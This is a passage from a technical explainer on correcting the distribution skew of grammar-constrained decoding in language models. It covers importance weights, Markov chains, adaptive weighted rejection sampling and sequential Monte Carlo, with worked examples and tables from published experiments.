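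| Source of seeds | SQLite | libxml2 |
|---|---|---|
| Random strings from the grammar, no language model | 25.04% | 8.49% |
| Masked decoding | 28.26% | 10.67% |
| ASAp, ten rounds | 28.71% | 10.66% |
| Priority, 2 steps | 29.99% | 12.10% |
| Priority, 5 steps | 32.66% | 12.62% |
| Priority, 10 steps | 33.70% | 12.81% |
| Uniform, 10 steps | 32.93% | 12.16% |
| Restart, 10 steps | 32.36% | 12.00% |

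The paper's main text gives higher figures for ASAp, 29.91% and 11.1%. These would put it above masked decoding on both targets but still below all the Markov chain results in the table. More steps helped every variant, which supports the idea that seeds closer to the model's distribution are better. Yet Restart, the variant closest to that distribution, had the lowest coverage of the three, and Priority had the highest. The paper suggests that Priority may be better at producing variants of the same output. If so, part of the gain comes from extra variety rather than fidelity to the model.

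The experimental settings also don't match the proof. The fuzzing runs used a top-p value of 0.9, which normally removes the least likely tokens at each step. Some valid outputs then can't appear, so the chain can at best converge to the target distribution for the truncated model. The runs also stopped at 512 tokens for XML and 1,024 for SQL, so an output's validity depended on the masked decoder finishing it within the limit.

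### What each method guarantees

All three methods return only valid outputs if they finish, but they offer different assurances about the skew.

| Method | Proven about the distribution | Way to reduce the remaining skew |
|---|---|---|
| AprAD | Nothing; simulations show less skew than masking | None in the standard version |
| AdapTrack | The model's odds among explored outputs, by a proof that appears incomplete | Reuse the estimates for later outputs |
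| Markov chain | Convergence, and never further from the target than masking in total variation | Run more steps |

AprAD also requires that later text can never fix an error. Melcer and colleagues give the example of an undefined name in Python. A later part of the same expression can define the name, so their checker has to accept it.

For a single answer, the Markov chain is the only one of the three methods that can get as close to the target distribution as the user wants, given enough steps. Separate chains also give independent outputs, which ASAp doesn't. But the user has to choose when to stop without knowing how far the chain still is from the target.

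## How do importance weights undo the skew?

The Markov chain chooses between two outputs by comparing their products of allowed masses. Importance sampling uses the same products as weights. It draws a batch of outputs under the mask, weights each by its product, and returns one with probability proportional to its weight. The outputs don't depend on each other, so a server can generate the whole batch at the same time.

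### Where the weights come from

Importance sampling is a general method for handling a distribution that is hard to sample from, called the target. You draw from an easier distribution, called the proposal, and weight each draw by its target probability divided by its proposal probability. The more often the proposal produces a draw relative to the target, the lower that draw's weight.

With masked decoding as the proposal, this ratio is Q(w)/M(w) = L(w)/Z, where L(w) is the product of the allowed masses along w. Z is unknown, but it is the same for every output, so it cancels when the sampler chooses among outputs in proportion to their weights. The sampler can therefore use L(w) as the weight. Masking already computes the allowed mass at each token in order to divide by it, so the sampler only has to multiply these masses together.

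Lew and colleagues describe this as a form of hindsight. In their example about the Fed, the allowed tokens have a tiny total probability after the fragment "mortg", so the whole output gets a tiny weight.

The average of L(w) over masked outputs is Z, so the mean weight of a batch is an unbiased estimate of the acceptance rate. This estimate is at least as precise as counting valid outputs among the same number of free samples. No weight exceeds 1, so the average of L² is at most Z. The variance of a weight is therefore at most Z(1 − Z), which is the variance of scoring one free sample as 1 if valid and 0 if invalid. If every valid output has the same L, a single masked output gives Z exactly, however small Z is.

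Weighting each output by P(w), its probability under the model, would count that probability twice, because masked decoding already draws probable outputs more often. In the five-bit example, every string has the same P(w), so these weights would all be equal and leave the skew unchanged.

Rejection sampling is also a form of importance weighting. Its proposal is the unmasked model, and it gives valid outputs a weight of 1 and the rest a weight of 0. Lew and colleagues point out that it has the same target distribution as weighted sampling from the masked model, and advise choosing the method whose weights vary less. Weights can also include checks that are too slow to run at every token. Loula and colleagues run such a check, for instance a set of test cases for a program, on each finished output and multiply the output's weight by the result.

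### Batches of coin tosses

In the five-bit example, 00000 has a weight of 1/16 and every other valid string has a weight of 1. Masked decoding produces 00000 half the time, so the mean weight is 1/2 × 1/16 + 1/2 × 1 = 17/32, which is Z.

Suppose a batch of two contains 00000 and 10110. The sampler returns 00000 with probability (1/16)/(1/16 + 1) = 1/17, exactly as the target requires. But a quarter of all batches contain 00000 twice, and then the sampler has to return it. Another quarter don't contain it at all. Averaging over all possible batches gives these probabilities:

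| Outputs in the batch | Chance of returning 00000 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% |
| 2 | 27.9% |
| 5 | 10.4% |
| 10 | 7.2% |
| 100 | 6.0% |
| Target | 5.9% |

With a batch of one output, the weight changes nothing, because there is no other output to choose. With larger batches, the remaining skew is roughly 0.1 divided by the batch size. This skew arises because each weight is divided by the batch's total weight. At any batch size, the weight on 00000 averages 1/32 per output, which is the correct value, and the total weight also has the correct average. But the average of a ratio generally differs from the ratio of the averages, and the difference shrinks toward zero only as the batch grows.

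Other methods do better on this example. Ordinary rejection is exact and needs 1.9 attempts on average, so weighting is a poor choice when most free outputs are valid. The Markov chain that always restarts from the beginning reaches 5.9% after generating ten outputs, compared with 7.2% for a weighted batch of ten. The chain's skew shrinks by about half with every step here, but keeping only one chain's state in memory requires generating the outputs one after another, while a batch takes only as long as its slowest output.

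### Effective sample size

A batch with one large weight and nine tiny ones isn't worth ten samples, since the sampler will almost always return the same output. The effective sample size measures how many equally weighted samples the batch is worth:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

The effective sample size equals the batch size if all weights are equal, and approaches 1 if a single weight dominates. Suppose ten outputs in the five-bit example include 00000 five times. The weights add up to 5.31 and their squares to 5.02, so the effective sample size is 5.31²/5.02, or about 5.6.

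For large batches, the effective sample size per output approaches Z² divided by the average of L², here 289/514 or 56%. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) relates this share to the chi-squared divergence, χ², another measure of the distance between target and proposal. The share is 1/(1 + χ²), where χ² equals the variance of the weights divided by Z². The paper also shows that importance sampling is accurate for any bounded quantity if the number of samples is much larger than 1 + χ².

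### How many samples a long output needs

In *The sample size required in importance sampling*, Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) prove that about exp(D) samples are necessary and sufficient for accurate estimates, where D is KL(Q ‖ M), the KL divergence from the target to the proposal. The result also covers weights known only up to a constant factor, such as L(w).

The threshold isn't perfectly sharp. It can shift up or down depending on how widely log(Q/M) varies among outputs drawn from the target. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) points out that this detail appears in the theorem but not in the abstract. "Necessary" also refers to the worst case. Below the threshold, the weighted samples give a badly wrong estimate of at least one quantity, though they may estimate others well. Chatterjee and Diaconis's example is the share of outputs whose Q/M is well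 below its typical value under the target. A small batch will probably contain only such outputs, so the estimated share is 100%, while the true share may be close to zero.

For masked decoding, averaging log(L/Z) over the target distribution gives

D = log(1/Z) − (average of log(1/L) over the target)

The first term alone would give exp(D) = 1/Z, the number of attempts that rejection sampling needs per accepted output. The second term is never negative, so the mask can only lower the threshold. If all valid outputs have the same L, D is zero and one sample is enough.

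Long outputs are difficult to correct because the divergences of independent parts add up, so the required number of samples multiplies. Suppose a valid output is a sequence of five-bit blocks, each of which must be 00000 or start with 1. Each block adds 0.47 to D.

| Blocks | Threshold for importance sampling, exp(D) | Attempts per sample with rejection, 1/Z |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 109 | 558 |
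| 20 | about 12,000 | about 312,000 |
| 40 | about 140 million | about 97 billion |

At 20 blocks, the variation in log(Q/M) could move the threshold by a factor of about 18 in either direction, which doesn't alter the picture. Importance sampling needs far fewer samples than rejection, but its cost is still exponential in the number of places where masking skews the odds. A program with dozens of such places would be out of reach. (Resampling partial outputs, as sequential Monte Carlo does, is a way to apply the weights before the output is finished.)

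The chi-squared criterion requires more samples. For 20 blocks, 1 + χ² is about 100,000, more than eight times the KL threshold. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) explains that the KL divergence averages the logarithms of the weights, which reduces the influence of rare, large ones, and that the gap between the two criteria can be arbitrarily wide. The relevant criterion depends on what one wants to estimate. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) shows that, for one class of quantities, about χ² samples are necessary whenever the weights have finite variance. Masked decoding always meets that condition because its weights never exceed 1.

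Short outputs need far fewer samples. At the highest KL(Q ‖ M) that Özgü and colleagues measured, 0.522, the threshold would be below two samples. Even if half of all masked outputs were of the rare kind that their measurement misses, the threshold would only double.

### A batch that looks better than it is

Weights can make a bad output less likely, but they can't add a good output that masked sampling never produced. Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues (2025) give an example with two-letter strings in *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling*. The model starts with *a* 90% of the time and *b* 10% of the time. The second letter is *a* 1% of the time after an *a*, and 99% of the time after a *b*. The constraint requires the second letter to be *a*, so the only valid strings are *aa* and *ba*.

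Masked decoding produces aa 90% of the time, with a weight of 0.01, and ba 10% of the time, with a weight of 0.99. The target probabilities are 8.3% for aa and 91.7% for ba. The weights are correct, but a batch of ten samples has a 35% chance of containing no ba. Drawing one output from a batch of ten in proportion to the weights therefore gives aa 39% of the time. With a batch of 50, this is still 10.6%.

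The five-bit pattern extended to 20 bits after the first is the opposite case, since masking overproduces the all-zero string. That string's weight is so small that, in practice, the sampler returns it only if the batch contains nothing else. With ten outputs per batch, this happens about once in a thousand batches. The divergence from target to proposal therefore determines the sample size needed. It is large when the proposal rarely produces outputs that are likely under the target, but stays moderate when the proposal just produces many outputs that are unlikely under the target.

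The effective sample size doesn't reveal the first problem. If all ten outputs are aa, all ten weights are equal and the effective sample size is 10, the maximum. But the mean weight is 0.01, while the true acceptance rate is 0.108. An unbiased estimate can be far too low in most small batches if it is much too high in a few.

Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that a related check, the variance estimated from the samples, has this flaw in general. For any tolerance, there is a number of samples at which the check will very probably pass, however far apart the target and proposal are. That number is extremely large in their proof, but the problem also appears at realistic sample sizes. They used 100 tosses of a fair coin to imitate 100 tosses of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The estimated standard deviation stayed fairly small up to a million draws, which gave a misleading impression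 of the actual error. They consider it possible, but have not proved, that self-normalised measures such as the effective sample size fail in the same way.

Chatterjee and Diaconis suggest another check: divide the largest weight in the batch by the sum of the weights, and average this ratio over many batches. If the average is below a small threshold such as 0.01, the batch is probably large enough. In the two-letter example with ten outputs, the average is about 0.5, because most batches that contain ba contain it only once or twice. Averaging over many batches reveals problems that can't be seen in a single batch, but it requires generating all of them. The check can still fail if the important output is so rare under the proposal that none of the batches contain it, as they show with an example of their own.

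### When checking every token is too slow

So far, computing the allowed mass has taken no extra work, because the mask already tests the whole vocabulary at every step. Grammar engines do this quickly with precomputed tables, but many other constraints have no such shortcut. For example, a chemistry library that checks whether a string can still become a valid molecule takes one string at a time, and calling it 100,000 times per token is usually impractical.

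Lipkin and colleagues' adaptive weighted rejection sampling checks only the tokens it draws. The sampler draws a token from the model's own distribution and keeps it if it passes the check. Otherwise, it removes the token from the distribution, rescales the rest and draws again. The accepted token has exactly the same distribution as in masked decoding, because removing forbidden tokens doesn't change the relative odds of the permitted ones.

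How many checks does this take? In simple rejection, which can draw the same forbidden token repeatedly, the average is 1/A, where A is the allowed mass. With removal, each forbidden token costs at most one check, and only if the sampler draws it before any permitted token. For a forbidden token with probability p, the chance of this is p/(p + A), so the average number of checks is

1 + sum of p/(p + A) over all forbidden tokens

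A forbidden token adds noticeably to the sum only if its probability is comparable to A or larger. In the PyTorch example, banning `rank` leaves an allowed mass of only 0.41% after `matrix_`. Simple rejection would need 244 checks on average. If the sampler instead removes `rank` after rejecting it once, it accepts the next token it draws, so it needs two checks.

Removal helps much less when the forbidden probability is spread across many tokens. If the allowed tokens have 1% of the probability and 100,000 forbidden tokens share the other 99% equally, both versions need about 100 checks. This case should be uncommon because language models usually concentrate their probability on a few tokens.

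### Estimating the allowed mass from a few draws

The sampler now has its token but has not computed A, which it needs for the weight. An unbiased estimate of A is enough. The sampler estimates each step's allowed mass independently, so the product of these estimates, which gives the output's weight, is noisy but correct on average. Large batches therefore still converge to the target distribution.

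The number of rejections can be used to estimate A, but the reciprocal of the number of draws is too high on average. In simple rejection, the number of draws up to the first success averages 1/A, but its reciprocal averages 0.69 when A is 0.5, and 0.047 when A is 0.01, which is almost five times too high. Weights based on this reciprocal would be too large for the outputs that masking overproduces.

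To correct this, the sampler keeps drawing until a second success, but doesn't use that second token. If there were n rejections in total, the estimate of A is 1/(n + 1). The probability of exactly n rejections before the second success is (n + 1) × A² × (1 − A)ⁿ. Multiplying by 1/(n + 1) and summing over all n gives A² × 1/A = A, so the estimate is unbiased. Further successes would reduce the noise, but Lipkin and colleagues find that one extra is enough in practice. The extra draws require more checks but no new call to the language model.

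Removing rejected tokens changes the formula. Let r be the total probability of the tokens rejected before the first success, and let n again count all rejections up to the second success. The estimate becomes

Â = (1 − r) / (n + 1)

In the five-bit example, you can check this by hand at any step after a leading 0, where the token 0 is permitted, 1 is forbidden, and each has probability 1/2.

| Draws | Probability | Estimate |
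|---|---|---|
| 0, then 0 | 1/4 | 1 |
| 0, then 1 (rejected), then 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 1 (rejected), then 0, then 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

The average is 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1/2, the true allowed mass. Individual estimates are off by a factor of up to two, but this noise has little effect here. It changes only the weight of 00000, which is small, and lowers the long-run effective sample size from 56.2% of the batch to 55.7%.

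The checker can also allow a token that cannot lead to a valid output, because any output that ends up invalid gets a weight of zero. But it must never reject a token that could still lead to a valid output, because that output could then never be sampled, and weights only apply to sampled outputs.

Lipkin and colleagues describe a variant that stops checking tokens once the rejected ones account for most of the probability at a step. An output at such a step would get a very low weight, so further checks would be mostly wasted. The variant no longer samples exactly from the masked distribution, and it sometimes returns a forbidden token with a weight of zero.

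### Fewer checks, and mixed evidence on accuracy

Lipkin and colleagues tested speed on 402 text patterns too complex for a finite automaton, such as brackets nested to any depth. This was their only task where checking the whole vocabulary was feasible. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, full masking took 6.91 seconds per output and rejection with removal took 0.13 seconds, which is about 50 times faster. Both methods sample from the same distribution, and the difference in how often their outputs matched the pattern (97.8% for full masking, 99.3% for rejection with removal) was within the margin of error.

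When the sampler also estimated the allowed mass, it typically checked only two or three tokens per step. Two is the minimum, so most steps involved at most one rejection. Complete outputs were generated about 120 times faster with a 1-billion-parameter model and 21 times faster with a 70-billion-parameter one. The gain was smaller with the larger model because running it takes up more of the total time. All the code was plain, unoptimised Python, so the comparison is weak evidence about grammars for which a fast engine exists.

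To test accuracy, they combined the estimated weights with resampling, using five outputs in parallel. The table compares this with a single free output, a single masked output, and ten free outputs from which the sampler discards the invalid ones. For the weighted methods, the table shows the accuracy of one output drawn in proportion to its weight.

| Task | Free model | Masked | Ten free outputs, invalid discarded | Five weighted outputs |
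|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-to-SQL | 53.0% | 56.9% | 60.0% | 60.8% |
| JSON documents | 68.3% | 78.1% | 84.5% | 90.3% |
| Formal planning goals | 3.2% | 18% | 20.5% | 52.8% |
| Molecules (drug-likeness score, 0 to 1) | 0.150 | 0.568 | 0.539 | 0.568 |
| Text patterns | 57.0% | 99.3% | 78.1% | 99.0% |

The gains over masking are clear for JSON and planning goals. For text-to-SQL, the 95% confidence intervals overlap (54% to 60% and 58% to 63%). There is no gain for molecules or text patterns. Lipkin and colleagues explain that on these two tasks the checker permits a prefix only if it has a valid continuation, so masking leads to fewer dead ends.

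This explanation also suggests that much of the improvement on the other tasks has little to do with the relative probabilities of valid outputs. The JSON task counts any document that fits the schema as correct. The checker misses some violations until the document is complete, so 22% of masked documents are invalid. Drawing five documents and giving the invalid ones zero weight would raise the score even if all the valid ones had equal weights. The same may be true of planning goals, where the check includes simulating a known plan to see whether it reaches the goal. Isolating the effect of the allowed masses would require comparing the method with a sampler that draws five masked outputs, discards the invalid ones and picks at random among the rest. Loula and colleagues tested the weights separately and credit them with part of their accuracy gains.

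The experiments give stronger support to drawing tokens from the masked distribution. Lipkin and colleagues also ran a sequential Monte Carlo method that draws tokens from the unmasked model and drops partial outputs once they break the rule. On molecules and text patterns, their own method did better with a single output than this alternative did with tens of parallel outputs. The weight has no effect when there is only one output, so this advantage comes entirely from masking.

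## What does sequential Monte Carlo add by resampling partial outputs?

Importance sampling applies its weights only after every output in the batch is complete. If most of the batch went wrong at the second token, the sampler still spends time finishing those outputs. Sequential Monte Carlo uses the same weights while the outputs are still being generated. When the weights become too uneven, it drops partial outputs with low weights and continues several copies of those with high weights.

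### The algorithm

The sampler starts with N empty outputs, called particles, each with a weight of 1. It then repeats three steps until every particle is complete:

1. Extend each unfinished particle x by one token, drawn under the mask.
2. Multiply the particle's weight by the allowed mass A(x) at that step.
3. If the effective sample size of the weights is below a threshold, resample: draw N new particles from the current ones, with replacement and in proportion to their weights. Each new particle gets the average of the old weights.

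At the end, the sampler returns one particle with probability proportional to its weight. Loula and colleagues give N/3 as an example threshold for resampling. Without resampling (step 3), the algorithm is importance sampling, and with a single particle it is masked decoding.

Resampling preserves each particle's weight on average. With N particles whose weights add up to W, a particle with weight w gets N × w/W copies on average, each with weight W/N, so the expected total weight of its copies is w. But resampling shifts computation towards particles with higher weights, whose copies can each continue differently.

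### Intermediate targets

At every length t, the weighted particles approximate a distribution over partial outputs, called an intermediate target:

Qₜ(x) = P(x) × v(x) / Zₜ

Here v(x) is 1 for a valid prefix and 0 otherwise, and Zₜ makes the probabilities sum to one. Qₜ covers prefixes of length t and outputs that ended earlier. As t grows, the probability of unfinished outputs shrinks, and Qₜ approaches the target Q.

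These intermediate targets differ from the distributions that prefixes of Q's outputs would follow, which use the expected future validity c in place of v. In the five-bit example, the share of prefixes starting with 0 should be 1/17 at every step. Under the intermediate targets, it is 1/2 after one bit, then 1/3, 1/5, 1/9 and finally 1/17. The share falls gradually because each target accounts for the trap only up to the current bit.

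As the number of particles grows, the distribution of the returned output converges to Q under mild conditions. For any number of particles, the average final weight is an unbiased estimate of the acceptance rate Z. But with, say, ten particles, there is no general limit on how far the distribution of the returned output can be from Q. The difference depends on how much the weights vary and when they start to vary.

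### Four particles and five bits

Suppose four particles have each generated one bit, and two of those bits are 0. The table shows one possible run in which the sampler resamples whenever the weights differ. Weights are relative to one another.

| Bits | Particles and weights | Chance that a copy starts with 0 | After resampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 (all 1) | – | no change |
| 2 | 00 (1/2), 00 (1/2), 10 (1), 11 (1) | 1/3 | 00, 10, 11, 11 |
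| 3 | 000 (1/2), 101 (1), 110 (1), 111 (1) | 1/7 | 101, 110, 111, 111 |
| 4 | 1010, 1101, 1110, 1111 (all 1) | – | no change |

By the third bit, resampling has removed the trapped particles, and all four particles now start with 1. Importance sampling would have completed both strings of zeros and then given each a weight of 1/16.

But resampling makes the returned output slightly worse here. Over all possible runs, four particles with resampling return 00000 19.9% of the time, while four complete weighted outputs return it 12.9% of the time, closer to the target of 5.9%. This happens because resampling is itself random. If three of the four particles start with 0, the first round of resampling has a 13% chance of discarding the only one that starts with 1. Making extra copies of particles that start with 1 has no offsetting benefit, because every string that starts with 1 is valid and has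 the same weight.

Resampling only when the effective sample size falls below a threshold avoids this loss. With four particles and a threshold of N/3, the effective sample size never falls that low before the last bit, so the result is 12.9%, the same as for importance sampling.

### Where resampling pays

Resampling helps when there is more text to generate and more chances for it to go wrong. The comparison below shows the correction methods with ten outputs on the earlier sequence of 20 five-bit blocks, each of which must be 00000 or start with 1.

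| Method | Share of 00000 among the blocks of the returned output |
|---|---|
| Masked decoding | 50% |
| Weights on ten complete outputs | about 33% |
| Ten particles, resampled after each block | 7.2% |
| Target | 5.9% |

Ten complete outputs are far too few, since none of them is likely to have avoided the trap in nearly every block. The best of the ten typically still has six or seven blocks of zeros. Resampling after each block lets the sampler correct one block at a time, so its skew is the same as for a weighted batch of ten single blocks, and stays at 7.2% however many blocks follow.

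The difference is even clearer in the estimate of Z, because with resampling the variation in the weights roughly adds up from block to block instead of multiplying, as it does for complete outputs. With 100 particles, the typical error is about 41% of Z, and matching that precision with complete outputs would take about 600,000 of them.

### When the penalty comes too late

The benefit of resampling depends on the allowed mass dropping soon after a mistake. In a modified version of the coin example, if the first bit is 0, the model always writes 0 for the next three bits, then writes 0 in last place with a probability of only 1/16. The string 00000 has the same probability, product of allowed masses and target probability as before, but the whole penalty now comes at the last bit.

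Every particle has a weight of 1 until the penalty is applied, so the effective sample size stays at its maximum and there is no reason to resample. The penalty is applied only once the text is finished. The sampler then has four complete outputs and their weights, which makes it equivalent to importance sampling, and it returns 00000 12.9% of the time.

This makes no difference for a single block, where early resampling didn't help anyway. In the sequence of 20 blocks, resampling after each block still works if each penalty comes at the end of its own block. But if all the penalties come at the last token of the whole text, ten particles are no better than ten weighted outputs, and about a third of the blocks are 00000 again.

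Real constraints differ in how early they expose a bad partial output. In the PyTorch example, a particle ending in `matrix_` loses more than 99% of its weight at the next token, so resampling would remove it almost at once. The same should happen to the fragment "mortg" in the Fed example. Violations of a limit on total length show up much later, as do failures of tests that can only run on a complete program.

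Resampling can even distort the results when penalties arrive at different times. Suppose the model writes A or B with equal probability, and the grammar then forces two more tokens. After A, the model gives the first forced token a probability of 1/10 and the second a probability of 1. After B, these probabilities are reversed. Their product is 1/10 in both cases, so masking and weighting complete outputs are both exact. But a sampler that resamples as soon as the weights differ removes most of the A particles before the penalty for B arrives. With ten particles, it returns A about 39% of the time instead of 50%. The N/3 threshold would usually prevent this, as would adding particles.

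### Many particles, one ancestor

Each round of resampling copies some particles and discards others, so the remaining particles increasingly share ancestors. With ten equally weighted particles, any two new particles have a one in ten chance of being copies of the same old one. On average, all ten descend from a single ancestor after fewer than 20 such rounds, and unequal weights make this happen sooner. The particles then share the same opening, though their latest tokens may still differ.

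If resampling leaves every particle with the same opening, the sampler can no longer revise it, even if it later turns out to be poor. The effective sample size doesn't show that the particles share an opening, because it returns to its maximum after each round of resampling, even if all the new particles are copies of one.

The final set is also a poor source of multiple outputs. A developer who wants 100 varied test files can't get them from one run of 100 particles if the particles share their first half. Separate runs give independent outputs, but each run then has fewer particles.

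Resampling less often helps, which is another reason for the threshold. Resampling at natural breaks also helps. For Python, Loula and colleagues compare particles after each complete line of code, so they don't compare a particle in the middle of a statement with one that has just finished a statement.

### From word segmentation to steering

Sequential Monte Carlo is much older than large language models. Loula and colleagues list earlier uses in language processing, from a 2011 method for splitting text into words to Lin and Eisner's *Neural Particle Smoothing for Sampling from Conditional Sequence Models* (2018). In sequential Monte Carlo, filtering means weighting a partial sequence by the evidence so far, while smoothing also uses evidence from later in the sequence. The allowed masses contain evidence only up to the current token, which is why the penalty comes late.

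Lew and colleagues brought the method to large language models in 2023 by describing steering as inference in a probabilistic program, which makes random choices and attaches scores to them. For masked decoding, the program draws each token under the mask and multiplies the score by the allowed mass. This program defines the target distribution Q. An inference engine can then run many copies of the program in parallel and resample them, without being rewritten for each new constraint.

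The same description covers tasks that masking can't handle, such as infilling, where the model fills gaps in a fixed text, and prompt intersection, where the output has to be a likely continuation of two different prompts. Lew and colleagues also changed the resampling step to keep the particles diverse. Their sampler considers several continuations of each particle and selects among them without replacement, so it can't select the same continuation twice. They supported the method mainly with worked examples, and the first broad test of accuracy came two years later.

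### Potentials

Loula and colleagues generalize the constraint to a set of potentials, which are functions that give each partial or complete output a non-negative score Φ. The target distribution becomes proportional to P(w) × Φ(w). A yes-or-no constraint is a potential with the values 1 and 0. Other potentials can express a preference, for example by halving the score of some outputs. The only condition is that if a partial output scores zero, all its continuations must also score zero.

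Running a program or simulating a plan is too slow to do for every token in the vocabulary. The sampler therefore draws tokens under the grammar's mask, runs the costly check only on the N extended particles, and multiplies each weight by

A(x) × Φ(xt) / Φ(x)

where Φ now stands for the costly potentials alone. Over a complete output, the ratios multiply to its final score. The scores of partial outputs therefore don't affect the distribution that the sampler approaches with many particles, but they do affect which particles survive until then.

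### Four tasks and seven methods

Loula and colleagues tested this on four tasks.

| Task | Model | Mask | Costly check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal inference: write the formal goal of a block-stacking problem | Llama 3.1 8B | Grammar of the planning language | Does a known plan lead to the goal written so far? |
| Molecules: write a new drug-like molecule after 20 examples | Llama 3.1 8B | Grammar of the notation | Can the string still become a valid molecule? |
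| Data science: write Python for a described problem | 70-billion-parameter Llama | None | Do the complete statements run on a test case without an error? |
| Text-to-SQL: write a query that answers a question | Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct | SQL grammar | Does each column belong to a table in the query? |

Molecules are scored from 0 to 1 on a standard measure of drug-likeness, and the other tasks are scored by the share of correct answers. All methods with weights or checks used ten particles. The table gives the expected score of one output drawn in proportion to its weight.

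| Method | Goal inference | Molecules | Data science | Text-to-SQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free model | 0.063 | 0.132 | 0.213 | 0.531 |
| Mask | 0.086 | 0.189 | – | 0.559 |
| Mask, allowed-mass weights | 0.083 | 0.228 | – | 0.597 |
| Mask, costly check | 0.289 | 0.392 | – | 0.581 |
| Mask, weights, resampling | 0.401 | 0.205 | – | 0.596 |
| Mask, weights, costly check | 0.257 | 0.404 | 0.346 | 0.618 |
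| Mask, weights, costly check, resampling | 0.419 | 0.577 | 0.407 | 0.620 |

The mask raises the score on every task that uses it, but by only 0.02 to 0.06. The compute-heavy check helps most on goal inference and molecules, where adding it to the mask more than doubles the score. On text-to-SQL, it adds only 0.022.

Adding the allowed-mass weights to the mask gives modest gains on text-to-SQL and molecules and none on goal inference. Loula and colleagues write that the weights help in three domains, but their results show gains in only two. When the compute-heavy check is already in use, adding the weights raises the text-to-SQL score from 0.581 to 0.618. The changes on the other two tasks, including a drop from 0.289 to 0.257 on goal inference, aren't statistically significant.

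The data science task uses no mask, because the model already writes grammatical Python reliably. The allowed mass is therefore always 1, so the task gives no evidence about the skew from masking. The rise from 0.213 to 0.407 comes entirely from the test case and from resampling on its results.

### The surprise in goal inference

Resampling makes little difference on text-to-SQL. On the other three tasks, it adds between 0.06 and 0.17 to accuracy when the compute-intensive check is used. The gain is larger on goal inference without the check, where resampling raises accuracy from 0.083 with the allowed-mass weights alone to 0.401, almost as high as the full method.

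Both methods have the same target distribution and use ten particles, so the difference must come from how they approximate that distribution. The most likely explanation is that masking skews these outputs badly and ten complete outputs are too few to correct the skew, as in the sequence of 20 blocks.

Loula and colleagues suggest that masking may cause less bias on these tasks than in ordinary prose, because the weights gave smaller gains than the other components. That seems right for text-to-SQL, but for goal inference it relies on the comparison without resampling, where the weights could have little effect.

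However, the effect may be specific to the model. With the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, the same change raised the goal inference score only from 0.037 to 0.052, which is within the margin of error. Resampling also didn't help on molecules without the compute-intensive check, as the score fell from 0.228 to 0.205. With the check, resampling raised the score from 0.404 to 0.577, presumably because the check gives an early signal that the grammar doesn't.

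### Small models and few particles

Loula and colleagues repeated the experiments with models about one eighth the size, using Llama 3.2 1B for three tasks and Llama 3.1 8B for data science.

| Task | Larger model, mask only | Smaller model, mask only | Smaller model, full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal inference | 0.086 | 0.046 | 0.125 |
| Molecules | 0.189 | 0.031 | 0.517 |
| Data science (no mask) | 0.213 | 0.114 | 0.285 |
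| Text-to-SQL | 0.559 | 0.250 | 0.348 |

The smaller model with the full method beats the larger one on every task except text-to-SQL. The comparison is uneven, because the smaller model generates ten outputs in parallel and uses an external check, while the larger model generates one output without it. The result is still useful for anyone who has a good checker but too little memory for a large model. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama, the full method also outscores Codex-002, an older 175-billion-parameter model that OpenAI trained for code.

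The number of particles matters less with resampling. On data science, molecules and text-to-SQL, five particles with resampling did at least as well as 50 complete outputs with the same weights and checks. On goal inference, ten particles beat 50 complete outputs. The tenfold reduction on text-to-SQL is weak evidence for resampling, because resampling didn't change the score there when the number of particles was the same. The reductions on the other tasks fit the theory well.

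### Closeness to the target, and accuracy

Do the more accurate methods also sample more faithfully? Loula and colleagues estimated

log Z − KL(R ‖ Q)

where R is the distribution of a method's outputs. As in the earlier comparison of samplers by KL(R ‖ P), the unknown log Z is the same for every method on a given problem, so a higher score means a smaller divergence from the target. But log Z differs between problems, so they chose one problem per task, the one with the median accuracy, and ran each method 100 times.

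Leaving out the weights gave a significantly worse score in all four domains. Resampling improved the score on data science and goal inference but made no significant difference on molecules or text-to-SQL.

Loula and colleagues consider this pattern consistent with the accuracy results, and for text-to-SQL and goal inference it partly is. On text-to-SQL the weights brought the clearest improvement in both closeness and accuracy, and on goal inference resampling improved both. But the weights brought the outputs closer to the target on goal inference and molecules without significantly raising the scores, and on molecules resampling raised the score by 0.17 without significantly changing closeness. With only one problem per task, these mismatches could be peculiar to the problems they chose, so the evidence for a link between closeness and accuracy is suggestive at best.

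They also grouped outputs with the same meaning, added up the weights in each group and compared the totals with the scores. A correlation of 1 would mean that weight and score rise together perfectly.

| Method | Goal inference | Molecules | Data science | Text-to-SQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights only | 0.138 | 0.218 | 0.217 | 0.810 |
| Weights, costly check | 0.677 | 0.570 | 0.289 | 0.796 |
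| Weights, costly check, resampling | 0.793 | 0.826 | 0.370 | 0.810 |

On text-to-SQL, the weights correlate well with correctness even without the check. This is encouraging, because a user could treat an answer's total weight as a measure of confidence in it. The rise on goal inference is less informative, because the check sets the weight of many wrong goals to zero, which almost guarantees a stronger correlation.

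### Programs that a model writes itself

Sequential Monte Carlo still needs a program to extend and score the particles. *Self-Steering Language Models* (Grand, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to write this inference program from the task description. The program then steered up to 32 copies of Llama-3.2-1B. If the program crashed, GPT-4o received the error message and tried again.

These programs often sample each particle's tokens using a prompt that describes the rule, but compute its weight using a more general prompt that asks only for fluent text. The target is then fluent text that obeys the rule. If a program forces the word "Glasgow" after "The year begins", for example, the particle's weight drops sharply and resampling removes the particle.

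The tasks were to write sentences and paragraphs that follow rules about word positions and character counts, and to solve a small set of puzzles such as writing poems and travel plans. For each task, the table gives the share of valid outputs, then GPT-4o-mini's fluency rating from 1 to 10.

| Method | Sentences | Paragraphs | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B alone | 0.04 / 9.00 | 0.60 / 7.78 | 0.08 / 8.72 |
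| Rejection sampling | 0.11 / 8.61 | 0.79 / 8.21 | 0.25 / 9.02 |
| Importance sampling | 0.87 / 5.30 | 0.80 / 6.25 | 0.38 / 5.65 |
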